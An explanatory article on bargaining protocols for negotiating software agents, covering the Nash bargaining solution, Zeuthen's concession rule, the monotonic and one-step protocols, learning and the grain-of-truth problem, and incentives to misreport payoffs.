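# Gradual concession protocols for bargaining between learning agents

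## The bargaining problem and three tests for a protocol

Bargaining arises when two or more parties can all gain from an agreement but prefer different agreements. A buyer and a seller may both profit from a sale at any price between 50 and 80 and still disagree about the price. A gradual concession protocol is a set of rules under which each party opens with a high demand and the parties then lower their demands step by step until these are compatible or the talks fail. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen wrote about this kind of bargaining in 1930, and computer scientists later adapted the idea for software agents that negotiate on someone's behalf.

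The procedures differ in what makes an agent concede. Under Zeuthen's rule, the agent less willing to risk a breakdown concedes next. Under alternating offers, the agents take turns proposing a deal, and each round of delay leaves them worse off. In infra-Bayesian haggling, proposed by the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, a learning agent plays the same game many times and lowers its demand whenever experience disproves an optimistic guess about the other agents.

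### Feasible payoffs and the Nash solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, measured each bargainer's satisfaction with an outcome by a number, called a payoff. An agreement between two agents is then a pair of payoffs, or a point in the plane, and the points for all the agreements open to them form the set of feasible payoffs. The disagreement point consists of the payoffs the agents get if they reach no agreement. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, stated the problem in terms of a feasible set S and a disagreement point s inside it.

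Nash assumed the set is compact (payoffs are bounded, and the set includes its boundary) and convex (every point on the straight line between two feasible points is also feasible). The set is convex if the agents can use lotteries. For example, if they can agree on either A or B, they can also agree to toss a coin between them, which gives expected payoffs halfway between those of A and B.

An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no available alternative is better for one agent and worse for none. Usually more than one agreement is efficient. If two agents divide a dollar, every division of the whole dollar is efficient, even giving all of it to one agent.

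Nash therefore added conditions. The solution must not be a point that both agents could improve on. Where the payoff set is symmetric between the agents, they must receive the same. If they would choose some point from a large set, they must choose it again from any smaller set that still contains it. And since the units of each agent's payoff are arbitrary, a change of units must not change the agreement. Only one point satisfies all of this, the feasible agreement with the largest value of

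(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs under the agreement and d₁ and d₂ the payoffs at the disagreement point. The expression is the Nash product, and the agreement that maximises it is the Nash bargaining solution.

To prove this, we can choose units so that the gains at the point with the largest product are (1, 1). No feasible pair of gains can then add up to more than 2. If one did, convexity would make every point on the line segment from that pair to (1, 1) feasible, and some of those points would have a product above 1. So the feasible set fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the agents and has one side along the line where gains sum to 2. In the square, (1, 1) is the only point that is both symmetric and efficient, so it must be the solution. Shrinking the square back to the original set keeps (1, 1) available, so it must be the solution there too.

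Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who have nine objects between them and no money. The product of their gains is largest when Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gives up things worth 8 to him and receives things worth 20, a gain of 12. Jack gives up things worth 4 to him and receives things worth 9, a gain of 5, so the product is 60. If Jack kept the toy, the gains would be closer to equal, at 8 and 6, but the product would fall to 48.

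### The prisoner's dilemma, played repeatedly

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting pays a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other does. Yet two defectors get 1 each where two cooperators would get 2.

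When the same players meet repeatedly, the payoffs of interest are long-run averages, which can take values that no single round offers. If player 1 always cooperates while player 2 alternates between cooperating and defecting, the payoffs alternate between (2, 2) and (0, 3) and average (1, 2.5). The averages that can be reached by mixing the four action pairs in any proportion form a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3). Its efficient edge runs from (0, 3) through (2, 2) to (3, 0).

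A player's security payoff is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Here that is 1, since a player who always defects never gets less than 1 in a round, while a player who cooperates may get 0. If failure to agree means permanent mutual defection, the disagreement point is (1, 1), which matches the two players' security payoffs. In general, the disagreement point and the security payoffs can differ. In the simple case that Nash treated, neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent, so a player can secure the disagreement payoff by refusing every deal. In a repeated game, the players still affect each other after bargaining fails, so their payoffs depend on how they then act and may be better or worse than what each could have guaranteed itself.

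The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the players' gains over (1, 1). At (2, 2) the gains are 1 and 1, so the product is 1. At (1, 2.5) they are 0 and 1.5, so the product is 0. Between these points, a payoff of x for player 1 leaves 3 − x/2 for player 2, and the product is (x − 1)(2 − x/2). Its slope, 2.5 − x, is positive from x = 1 to x = 2, so the product is largest at (2, 2). The other half of the efficient edge is a mirror image, so the Nash bargaining solution is (2, 2), permanent mutual cooperation.

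### Bargaining by offers and bargaining through play

All of this identifies an agreement without describing how the agents would reach it. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, proposed a second way to derive a solution, which is to model the negotiation itself as a game of separate moves. Endriss (2006), in the lecture slides *Bilateral Negotiation*, separates two components of such a model, the protocol and the strategies. The protocol is the public set of rules that determines which moves are legal, when bargaining ends and what the outcome is. A strategy is an agent's private rule for choosing among the legal moves. Some guarantees come from the protocol alone. For example, if the rules let an agent refuse any deal, it can always fall back on the disagreement point. Other guarantees, especially efficiency, usually depend on the agents' strategies.

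In bargaining by offers, the agents exchange proposals, and an accepted deal binds them. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the two players would sign a contract to cooperate, and a court or software would enforce it. In bargaining through repeated play, there is no contract. The moves are the actions of the game itself, each with an immediate payoff, and an agreement is only a pattern that both players keep up. Either player can break it in the next round, and the other finds out afterwards. Some patterns also depend on timing. For example, average payoffs of (1, 2.5) are stable only if player 1 can tell a scheduled defection from a betrayal.

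The distinction is less clear for programs that can inspect one another. The online essay *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* starts from four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma between players who know each other's source code and can therefore make binding agreements without an outside enforcer.

A learning agent that bargains by offers treats the other side's proposals and refusals as evidence about what the other wants or will accept, and adjusts its next proposal. In repeated play, it uses the other's actions to revise its expectation of how the other will respond. Learning against another learner is harder than learning about a fixed environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard reinforcement learning amounts to doing more of what worked in the past, which is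 sound only while the environment stays the same. If a player defects profitably for fifty rounds, its opponent may learn from those rounds to defect as well.

### Efficiency, security and robustness

Endriss lists seven desirable properties of a negotiation mechanism, including fairness, simplicity and stability (no agent has a reason to abandon its strategy). Three tests matter most for agents that are still learning. A protocol passes the efficiency test if its outcome is Pareto-efficient, the security test if it guarantees each agent at least its security payoff however the others behave, and the robustness test if it still passes the other two when the agents start with different beliefs.

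An outcome can be efficient without being secure. If player 1 always cooperates and player 2 always defects, the result is (0, 3). It is efficient because every alternative is worse for player 2, but it leaves player 1 below the 1 it could have guaranteed itself. Two players who always defect are secure, but each earns one unit less per round than if both cooperated. Roth showed that Nash's conditions still lead to the same solution if one replaces Pareto efficiency with individual rationality, which roughly requires an agreement to improve on no agreement. That result applies to a rule that assigns an agreement to every bargaining problem and obeys Nash's other conditions. A particular pair of strategies need not obey them, so one has to check a protocol's efficiency separately.

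A protocol needs a robustness test because game theory often assumes a common prior, meaning that agents start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have since observed. There is no particular reason to expect this of two systems that different developers trained on different data.

### Four things to disagree about

Agents can hold different beliefs about each other's payoffs. Nash avoided this problem by assuming that each bargainer fully knows the other's tastes. The assumption matters for concessions because a concession is a proposal that the other agent likes better than the previous one, and Endriss observes that an agent has to know its opponent's payoffs to make one. For example, if Bill thinks that Jack has no use for a whip, he is unlikely to offer it as a concession.

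The players can also disagree about future behaviour even when they know all the payoffs. Suppose each holds out for an average payoff of 2.5 and expects the other to give in after ten rounds of mutual defection. They cannot both get 2.5, because (2.5, 2.5) is outside the feasible set. Both receive 1 per round while they wait, and after the tenth round at least one of them has to revise its expectations.

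Bargaining power is anything that lets an agent get more from the same set of feasible payoffs, such as patience, a credible commitment, or the right to make the last offer. Nash assumed equal bargaining skill and expressed this in his symmetry condition. If each agent believes it is the more patient one, both expect the larger share. Beliefs about power lead to predictions about behaviour, but different evidence bears on each. A deadline or a rival buyer can change an agent's view of who is stronger before anyone has made a move.

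The remaining source of disagreement is fairness, which agents can dispute even when they agree on every fact. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced some of Nash's conditions and derived a different unique solution, the efficient point at which both agents get the same fraction of their greatest possible gain. In the prisoner's dilemma the two solutions coincide at (2, 2). Suppose that the players negotiate over binding joint plans, and that a law forbids any plan in which player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates. Player 1 can then hope for at most 2, a gain of 1, while player 2 can still hope for 2.5, a gain of 1.5. Nash's solution remains (2, 2), because the law removed only points that his solution would not have selected. The equal-fraction solution is (1.75, 2.125), where each player gets three quarters of its greatest possible gain.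 If player 1 insists on Nash's solution and player 2 on the other, they demand 2 and 2.125, and no plan can give them both. If neither gives way, each ends up with 1.

### The grain-of-truth problem

An agent can try to handle uncertainty about another agent's future behaviour with Bayesian learning: it assigns a prior probability to each strategy the other might follow, updates on what the other does, and plays the best reply. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proves that if players in an infinitely repeated game start with beliefs compatible with the strategies they actually use, their predictions become accurate and play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best reply to the others. It is enough for each prior to give some positive probability to the opponent's true strategy, a "grain of truth". This condition is hard to meet because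 an agent that computes the best reply to a whole class of strategies usually needs more computing power than any strategy in the class. An opponent that reasons in the same way is then outside the class too, so its prior probability is zero and no evidence can raise it.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) shows how easily the condition fails. Its example starts with a family of strategies that cooperate until a chosen round, or until the opponent defects, and then always defect. The best reply to any beliefs over this family is also in the family, so two Bayesian players learn to predict each other. If the family also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action, the best reply is no longer in it. Even without tit-for-tat, efficiency is not guaranteed, because the players either always cooperate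 or, from some round on, always defect.

Impossibility results apply to large classes of strategies. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, found very simple games in which players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately. They add small random amounts to the payoffs. In a game such as matching pennies, where a predictable player loses, a rational player randomises only if both actions have exactly the same expected payoff, and after the random change they almost never do. So the players do not randomise, and either they fail to predict each other or one of them passes up an easy win.

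*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gets around these results with a class that contains every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs over the class. The construction relies on a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will do, even programs that consult the oracle, and that may answer at random where a definite answer would contradict itself. All the players must share the same oracle. A computer can approximate it ever more closely, but cannot determine at any given time how close the approximation is. This proves that a large class with a grain of truth exists, but it is much less useful for two agents that were built separately and share no oracle. The equilibrium that the players approach may also still be inefficient. Haggling instead uses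 hypotheses that describe the other agents only in part, so one of them can be true even when no agent can hold a complete model of another.

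## Known payoffs: the monotonic concession protocol with Zeuthen's rule

Bargaining is easiest to analyse when each agent knows every available deal and what each deal is worth to both sides. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989), in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, studied this case with two postmen. Each has a bag of letters to deliver on foot, and the two can save walking by exchanging letters before they set out. A deal is a division of all the letters between them. Its payoff to a postman is the distance it saves him compared with delivering his original letters. If they fail to agree, each delivers his original letters and both payoffs are 0.

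In this example, two agents, A and B, have six possible deals worth (10, 1), (9, 4), (8, 6), (6, 7), (4, 8) and (1, 9), where A's payoff comes first. Every deal is efficient, because switching to any other leaves one agent worse off. Without an agreement both get 0, so the Nash product of a deal is A's payoff times B's. The products are 10, 36, 48, 42, 32 and 9, so Nash's solution is (8, 6). No lottery over the six deals has a higher product.

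### The rules of the protocol

The monotonic concession protocol lets the agents close the gap between their favourite deals in rounds. Endriss (2006), in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, gives these rules for two agents:

1. In the first round, both agents propose a deal at the same time. They may propose any deal.
2. If an agent likes the other's proposal at least as much as its own, the talks end and the other's proposal becomes the deal. If this is true of both agents, a coin toss decides between the two proposals.
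3. If there is no agreement, both agents move again at the same time. Each either concedes, by proposing a deal that is better for the other agent than its previous proposal, or stands by its previous proposal.
4. If both stand in the same round, the talks end in conflict and both get their disagreement payoffs. Otherwise the agents return to step 2.

The coin toss matters only when the proposals coincide or cross. If A proposes (6, 7) and B proposes (8, 6), each agent has offered the other more than the other asked for, and a coin toss decides between the two proposals. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's version, the proposal with the higher product wins, here (8, 6), and the agents toss a coin only if the products are equal. Their version also allows only efficient deals and defines a concession as a proposal that lowers the proposer's own payoff. This is equivalent to requiring that the other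 agent's payoff rise, because among efficient deals, one that is worse for the proposer is better for the other agent.

The talks always end if the number of deals is finite. Each concession gives the other agent more than the previous proposal did, so an agent can never return to an earlier proposal and eventually runs out of new ones. A round without a concession ends the talks. In the six-deal example, the opening proposals are at most five places apart on the list, and each round with a concession closes the gap by at least one place, so the talks can last at most five rounds after the first. An agent that is willing to concede can always do so by adopting the other's proposal.

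With infinitely many deals, the talks can go on forever. Suppose two agents are dividing a dollar and both open by demanding 90 cents. If each lowers its demand by 10 cents, then by 5, then by 2.5, halving the step each time, neither demand ever falls below 70 cents. The protocol allows each of these concessions, but the two demands always add up to more than a dollar. An agent may also fail to finish computing its next move, so Endriss suggests a deadline, after which silence counts as a refusal to concede.

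Each agent can check whether the other is following the rules. When B changes its proposal, A compares its own payoffs from the old and new proposals, and does not need to know B's payoffs. An outside observer cannot make this check without knowing A's payoffs, which A may want to keep private. An agent does need to know the other's payoffs to make a concession.

The rule against retreating also assumes that payoffs stay fixed during the talks. Endriss mentions perishable goods, which lose value to the seller over time, so a buyer may benefit from lowering its offer. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession* describes a related problem in automated freight negotiation.

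In freight negotiation, prices can move between one offer and the next. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) explains that a formula that sets each offer from the current price range can then produce an offer lower than the one before, which breaks the protocol. The paper proposes a method that keeps offers monotonic when prices shift. It also cites work by Winoto in which a protocol that allows retreats produced more total surplus between fully rational agents but lost this advantage as the agents became less rational.

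### Zeuthen's rule for who concedes

The protocol allows almost any pattern of concessions. An agent that concedes too often gets a poor deal, and one that concedes too rarely risks a conflict. Zeuthen's rule is a strategy for the protocol that settles when to concede and how far. The agent opens with the deal it likes best and then compares the two agents' willingness to risk conflict. For A this is

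Z_A = (A's payoff from its own proposal − A's payoff from B's proposal) / (A's payoff from its own proposal − A's disagreement payoff).

The numerator is what A loses by accepting B's proposal, and the denominator is what A loses if the talks fail. B's ratio, Z_B, has the same form with A and B swapped. The agent with the lower ratio concedes, and if the ratios are equal, both concede.

Suppose A opens with (10, 1) and B with (1, 9). A would lose 9 of the 10 it is holding out for if it accepted B's proposal, and all 10 in a conflict, so A's ratio is 0.9. Zlotkin and Rosenschein explain the ratio as a probability. If A thinks B will refuse to concede with probability p, holding out gives A 10 × (1 − p) on average, while accepting gives it 1 for certain. Holding out is better as long as p is below 0.9. The ratio is therefore the highest risk of conflict that A should take to hold out for its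 own proposal.

Under Zeuthen's rule, an agent makes the smallest sufficient concession, where sufficient means large enough that the other agent must concede next. Suppose A has proposed (10, 1) and B has proposed (6, 7). A's ratio is 0.40 and B's is 0.86, so A has to concede. Moving to (9, 4) would leave A at 0.33 and B at 0.43, and A would have to concede again. Moving to (8, 6) would leave A at 0.25 and B at 0.14, and B would have to concede next, so A proposes (8, 6).

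Zeuthen set out this reasoning in the fourth chapter of his 1930 book *Problems of Monopoly and Economic Warfare*, twenty years before Nash published his solution. John Harsanyi connected the two theories in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games* (1956). According to Bishop's *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining* (1964), Harsanyi translated Zeuthen's theory into modern utility terms and showed that it implies the same outcome as Nash's. Zlotkin and Rosenschein used the name "Zeuthen strategy" in their 1989 paper on the postmen. Endriss credits the name "monotonic concession protocol" to Rosenschein and Zlotkin's *Rules of Encounter* (1994), a book on negotiation between computers.

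### A complete run

The table follows both agents through the six-deal example when both use Zeuthen's rule.

| Round | A proposes | B proposes | A's ratio | B's ratio | Who concedes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 1) | (1, 9) | 0.90 | 0.89 | B |
| 2 | (10, 1) | (4, 8) | 0.60 | 0.88 | A |
| 3 | (9, 4) | (4, 8) | 0.56 | 0.50 | B |
| 4 | (9, 4) | (6, 7) | 0.33 | 0.43 | A |
| 5 | (8, 6) | (6, 7) | 0.25 | 0.14 | B |
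| 6 | (8, 6) | (8, 6) | | | Agreement |

In round 1, B's ratio is 8/9, slightly below A's 9/10, so B makes the first concession. Its offer of (4, 8) gives A less reason to risk a conflict, because A would now lose 6 instead of 9 by accepting. A's ratio falls to 0.60, so A has to concede next. The concessions continue in the order B, A, B, A, B until both agents propose (8, 6), the deal with the largest Nash product.

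### Why the agents reach the Nash solution

This happens because the agent with the lower ratio is always the one whose proposal has the lower Nash product. To see why, write A's proposal as (a, b) and B's proposal as (c, d), with A's payoff first in both and the disagreement point at (0, 0). Then

Z_A = (a − c)/a = 1 − c/a, and Z_B = (d − b)/d = 1 − b/d.

So Z_A is less than or equal to Z_B exactly when c/a is greater than or equal to b/d. Multiplying both sides by a × d, which is positive, turns this into

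c × d ≥ a × b.

The left side is the product of B's proposal and the right side is the product of A's. A therefore concedes when its proposal has the lower product, and both agents concede when the products are equal. If the disagreement payoffs are not 0, we can first subtract them from the other payoffs, and the same proof applies to the products of the gains.

In the run above, the products of A's and B's proposals were 10 and 9 in round 1, then 10 and 32, 36 and 32, 36 and 42, and finally 48 and 42. Each concession raised the lower product above the other.

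The agents also cannot settle too early on a deal with a smaller product. Suppose a single deal, m, has the largest product. Each agent opens with its favourite deal, which it likes at least as much as m. Whenever an agent has to concede, moving to m would be enough, because no other deal has as large a product. The smallest sufficient concession therefore never takes an agent past m. A's proposals always give A at least as much as m does, and the same holds for B, so the two proposals can be compatible only when both are m. If several deals tie for the largest product, the agents may end up proposing two different ones, which causes the problem described below.

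Two agents that follow Zeuthen's rule therefore pass the efficiency test when a single deal has the largest product. They don't need to compute the Nash solution in advance, because in each round they compare only the two current proposals. Each agent's payoff units don't affect the outcome, because changing them multiplies the numerator and denominator of that agent's ratio by the same number.

The comparison between the two agents is essential. *A Multi-Agent Consensus Protocol for Stable Software Remodularization* (2026) uses concessions to regroup the modules of a large program, and its implementation took an average of 1.24 seconds per step for a system of 113 modules. The paper describes Zeuthen's strategy as conceding only when an agent would lose less by conceding than by breaking off the negotiation. This condition is much weaker than the one in the proof, because it requires only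 that an agent's own ratio be below 1, which is true whenever the other's proposal is better than conflict. Under this condition, both agents would concede in round 1 of the example.

### Harsanyi's derivation

Other rules for conceding may seem just as natural as Zeuthen's. Harsanyi therefore derived the rule from more basic assumptions, which Endriss lists in his lecture slides:

- **Symmetry:** both agents follow the same strategy.
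- **Knowledge:** each agent correctly estimates the probability that the other will definitely reject a given proposal.
- **Monotonicity:** an agent is never less likely to refuse when accepting would cost it more.
- **Expected payoff:** an agent concedes exactly when this gives it a higher expected payoff than standing.

Let p_A be the probability that A refuses B's proposal, and p_B the probability that B refuses A's. By the expected-payoff calculation above, A concedes if Z_A is below p_B and keeps its proposal if Z_A is above p_B. B does the same with Z_B and p_A. Until the agents agree, Z_A and Z_B lie strictly between 0 and 1 as long as both proposals are better than conflict for both agents.

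Only three combinations of behaviour are then consistent: A concedes and B refuses, B concedes and A refuses, or both randomise, each refusing with a probability equal to the other's ratio. If both agents were certain to refuse, A would expect refusal with probability 1, which is above its ratio, so A would concede. If both were certain to concede, A would expect refusal with probability 0, so A would do better to refuse.

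Symmetry requires that the same formula be used to calculate each agent's probability of refusing from the two ratios. Monotonicity rules out any formula under which the agent with the higher ratio concedes and the other does not. This leaves Zeuthen's rule, under which the agent with the lower ratio concedes.

The derivation has two gaps. First, randomising also satisfies the monotonicity assumption as Endriss states it, because each agent's probability of refusing then depends only on the other's ratio and never falls as the agent's own loss grows. Endriss describes the solution as only "almost" uniquely determined. Second, when the ratios are equal, Zeuthen's rule requires both agents to concede, but if B is certain to concede, A gets more by not conceding. Endriss notes that this case needs an additional assumption about simultaneous concessions.

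The expected-payoff calculation also simplifies by assuming that if A accepts B's proposal, that proposal becomes the deal. But B may accept A's proposal at the same moment, and then a coin toss decides. Endriss shows that correcting this does not change who concedes. The highest risk A should accept becomes its loss from accepting B's proposal divided by the sum of its payoffs from the two proposals. In round 1 of the example, A's threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.82 and B's from 0.89 to 0.80, so B's is still lower.

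### Testing the knowledge and symmetry assumptions

The knowledge assumption requires more than knowing the other agent's payoffs. In round 5 of the example, A proposes (8, 6) and B proposes (6, 7). Suppose both agents know all the payoffs, but each believes there is only a 10 per cent chance that the other will refuse to concede. Standing is then worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 to A and 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 to B, while accepting the other's proposal is worth 6 to each. Both agents therefore stand and get 0.

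Each agent maximised its expected payoff and was wrong only about what the other would do. Expected-payoff reasoning therefore leads to the efficient deal only if the agents' beliefs about each other are accurate, so it fails the robustness test. If both agents have committed to Zeuthen's rule, they can avoid this problem because they no longer act on those beliefs, but then we have to explain why they would commit to it.

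Harsanyi's answer rests on an assumption of symmetry, which the economist Thomas Schelling disputed in *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games* (1958). Schelling quotes Harsanyi's reason for it, which is that a rational bargainer will not expect a rational opponent to make larger concessions than he would make himself under similar conditions. Schelling imagines two players who can share $100 if they agree how to divide it. They readily agree on $80 for one and $20 for the other. The player with $20 had expected the other to demand $80, and knew that the other expected him to yield. All of their expectations were correct and consistent with each other. Schelling argues that we can call either player mistaken only if we make symmetry part of the definition of rationality.

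The obvious reply is that the players need some way to arrive at the same expectation, and an equal split stands out among the 9,999 ways to divide $100 in whole cents so that both get something. Schelling agrees that something has to stand out, but argues that it need not be symmetry. For instance, the players might both have read that an earlier pair divided the money 80 to 20. When he asked people to pick the same square of a small grid without communicating, a substantial majority succeeded.

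Schelling's objection shows only that rationality alone does not commit an agent to Zeuthen's rule, which may still be a good strategy. The objection matters less when one company builds both agents, because it can give them the same rule. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) considers agents built by different designers, each of whom cares only about their own agent's success. Such a designer will install Zeuthen's rule only if it is a good reply to whatever strategy the other designer chooses.

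### The last-step problem

Ideally, Zeuthen's rule would be a best reply to itself. A designer could then announce that their agent follows the rule without giving the other designer a reason to choose another strategy. This holds in the six-deal example, where a Zeuthen player in A's position never concedes beyond (8, 6), so B cannot get more than 6 by departing from the rule.

The rule fails when two deals tie for the largest product. Suppose there are only two deals, (4, 2) and (2, 4). A proposes (4, 2), B proposes (2, 4), and both ratios are 0.5. Under Zeuthen's rule, both concede, so each adopts the other's proposal and the coin toss between the two deals gives them 3 each on average. But one concession would have been enough to reach an agreement, so if A knows that B will concede, A can stand firm and get 4 instead of 3.

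The choice in this round is itself a small game, with A's payoff first:

| | B concedes | B stands |
|---|---|---|
| A concedes | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A stands | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken. Each agent wants to stand if the other concedes, and to concede if the other stands. The game has two equilibria in which one agent stands and the other concedes, but the agents have no obvious way to decide which one concedes.

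Zlotkin and Rosenschein proposed an extended Zeuthen strategy in which the agents randomise at this point. Let q be the probability that B concedes. A's expected payoff is 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q if it concedes and 4q if it stands. These are equal when q = 2/3, and the same calculation applies to B. When both agents concede with probability 2/3, neither can gain by changing its behaviour, but there is a 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 chance that both stand and the talks end in conflict. Each agent's average payoff is 8/3, compared with 3 if both had conceded.

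Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe this as the only equilibrium. It is the only one in which both agents use the same strategy, a condition they require for a strategy that a designer can publish.

More generally, suppose that an agent gets l from the deal if it concedes alone and h if the other concedes alone. The agent is indifferent between conceding and standing firm when the other concedes with probability 2l/(l + h), which falls as l falls. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's extreme example, two postmen each have one letter for the same address, so one can carry both while the other stays behind. The one who carries them saves nothing, so l is 0 and the probability is also 0. Neither postman ever concedes, and the talks are certain to fail, even though one of them could have saved the whole walk without making the other walk any farther.

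One remedy is to let the agents propose lotteries. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that Zeuthen's rule is an equilibrium for the postmen if they can propose who will carry which letters with what probability. Lotteries also help with (4, 2) and (2, 4). A fair coin toss between them is worth (3, 3), with a product of 9, while each deal alone has a product of 8. The coin toss becomes the single best proposal, so if A stands by (4, 2), it will have to concede in the next round. If the agents can vary the probabilities only in steps of one percentage point, the number of proposals stays finite and the talks still have to end.

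### The one-step protocol

If the agents know all the payoffs and expect to finish at the Nash solution, they could skip the rounds. In the one-step protocol, which Endriss attributes to Rosenschein and Zlotkin, each agent makes one proposal, and the proposal with the higher Nash product becomes the deal. A coin toss breaks ties. An agent's best strategy is to find the deals with the largest product and propose the one it likes best.

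In the six-deal example, both agents propose (8, 6). If B proposes (6, 7) instead, the deal is still (8, 6), because B's product of 42 is less than 48. When the deals are (4, 2) and (2, 4), A proposes (4, 2), B proposes (2, 4), and the coin toss gives each of them 3 on average. Neither can do better by proposing something else, and there is no risk of conflict. This protocol is therefore both efficient and stable, while the monotonic protocol with Zeuthen's rule cannot be both when there is a tie at the last step.

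*Privacy Policy Negotiation in Social Media* (2014), whose software agents negotiate for users with conflicting privacy preferences, chose the one-step protocol over the monotonic one on the grounds that the monotonic protocol's strategies can be stable or efficient but not both. That claim is too strong in general, since Zeuthen's rule is both when a single deal has the largest product, but the concern is fair for a designer who cannot rule out ties.

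Endriss asks in his slides why anyone would agree to the one-step protocol. Its rules contain the Nash solution from the start, so an agent with a different idea of a fair deal will not find them persuasive. Someone also has to know both agents' payoffs to compare the products, which gives the agents a reason to misreport them. The monotonic protocol leaves each agent free to refuse, and its rules don't specify which deal is right. Endriss studies it mainly because it resembles how people ordinarily negotiate.

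### An opponent that stops conceding

The freedom to refuse hurts an agent whose opponent does not follow Zeuthen's rule. The results below follow directly from the protocol's rules and are not published theorems.

Suppose B opens the six-deal example with (6, 7) and never changes its proposal. A, which follows Zeuthen's rule strictly, concedes from (10, 1) to (8, 6). A's ratio is now 0.25 and B's is 0.14, so it is B's turn to concede. Both agents stand, so both get 0, although A could have had 6 by accepting B's proposal.

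No deal is worth less than 0 to either agent, so a Zeuthen player never does worse than the disagreement point. But Zeuthen's rule does not guarantee A its security payoff within the protocol, which is 1. A can guarantee itself 1 by conceding in every round until there is an agreement, because the talks then cannot end in conflict and the worst deal on the list gives A 1. Under the one-step protocol, A can guarantee itself 8 by proposing (8, 6), because no proposal by B has a higher product and B cannot refuse.

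A could add an exception to its strategy and accept (6, 7) if B will not concede. This would save A from conflict, but an opponent that knows about the exception has good reason to hold out for (6, 7). If the exception covers any offer better than conflict, the opponent can hold out for (1, 9). Schelling describes a similar tactic in which a player leaves an offer and walks out through a one-way turnstile, so the other player can only take the offer or get nothing. The tactic works against a player who responds to the new situation, but a strict Zeuthen player would let the talks fail, leaving both worse off.

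A also gets very little warning. In the run in the table, B can follow Zeuthen's rule for the first five rounds and then end the talks in the sixth by refusing to make its final concession. Until that refusal, B behaves exactly like an agent that will go on to accept (8, 6).

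## Hidden payoffs: conceding without knowing what the other side wants

The monotonic concession protocol requires each new proposal to be better for the other agent, and an agent that knows only its own payoffs can break this rule by accident. Suppose the six-deal example also contained a deal worth (7, 3), and A wanted to concede from (9, 4). Moving to (7, 3) lowers A's payoff by 2, so A sees it as a concession, but it also lowers B's payoff by 1. This mistake is easy to make when a deal covers several issues, such as price, delivery date and warranty, because a seller can give up something that matters to it but not to the buyer.

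### What an agent gains by lying

The agents could tell each other their payoffs, but each would have a reason to lie. Suppose they report their payoffs in the original six-deal example and adopt the deal with the largest product. B's true payoffs are 1, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9. If B claims that the second and third deals are worth only 2 and 3, the products become 10, 18, 24, 42, 32 and 9. The agents choose (6, 7) instead of (8, 6), so B gains 1 and A loses 2.

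An agent can also lie about the tasks it has to do. In an example from Endriss, Ann and Bob each have letters for the same two addresses, one 2 units to the left of the post office and the other 1 unit to the right. Delivering to both and returning means walking 6 units. If they split the work, the one who goes left walks 4 and saves 2, and the one who goes right walks 2 and saves 4. The product of their savings is 8 either way, so a coin toss decides who goes where, and each expects to save 3.

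Now suppose Bob hides his letter for the right-hand address. He appears to need a walk of only 4, to the left and back, so sending him left seems to save him nothing. The only split with a positive product sends Ann left and Bob right. Bob delivers the hidden letter on the way and saves 4, while Ann saves 2.

Bob can get the same result by inventing a letter for an address beyond the right-hand one, so that he appears to have to go that way anyway. Ann could catch this lie by asking to see the letter, but she cannot do the same with a hidden letter because she does not know it exists.

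Sometimes each agent knows the other's task but not how much the other values it. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein give the example of two cars at an intersection. Each driver can tell from the other car's lane where it is going, but not how much getting there is worth to its driver. Zlotkin and Rosenschein have the agents declare these values before negotiating, and compare a strict mechanism, which is more stable, with a tolerant one, which is more efficient.

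### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that a conflict of this kind is unavoidable even when one seller and one buyer bargain over a single object. Their theorem has these conditions:

- **Private values:** each side knows what the object is worth to itself, and this says nothing about what it is worth to the other.
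- **Overlapping ranges:** each value can lie anywhere in a known range, and the two ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile.
- **Money:** both sides care only about their expected gain in money.
- **Voluntary participation:** neither side expects to lose by taking part, whatever its value.
- **No subsidy:** no outsider adds money to the deal.

Under these conditions, no protocol has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

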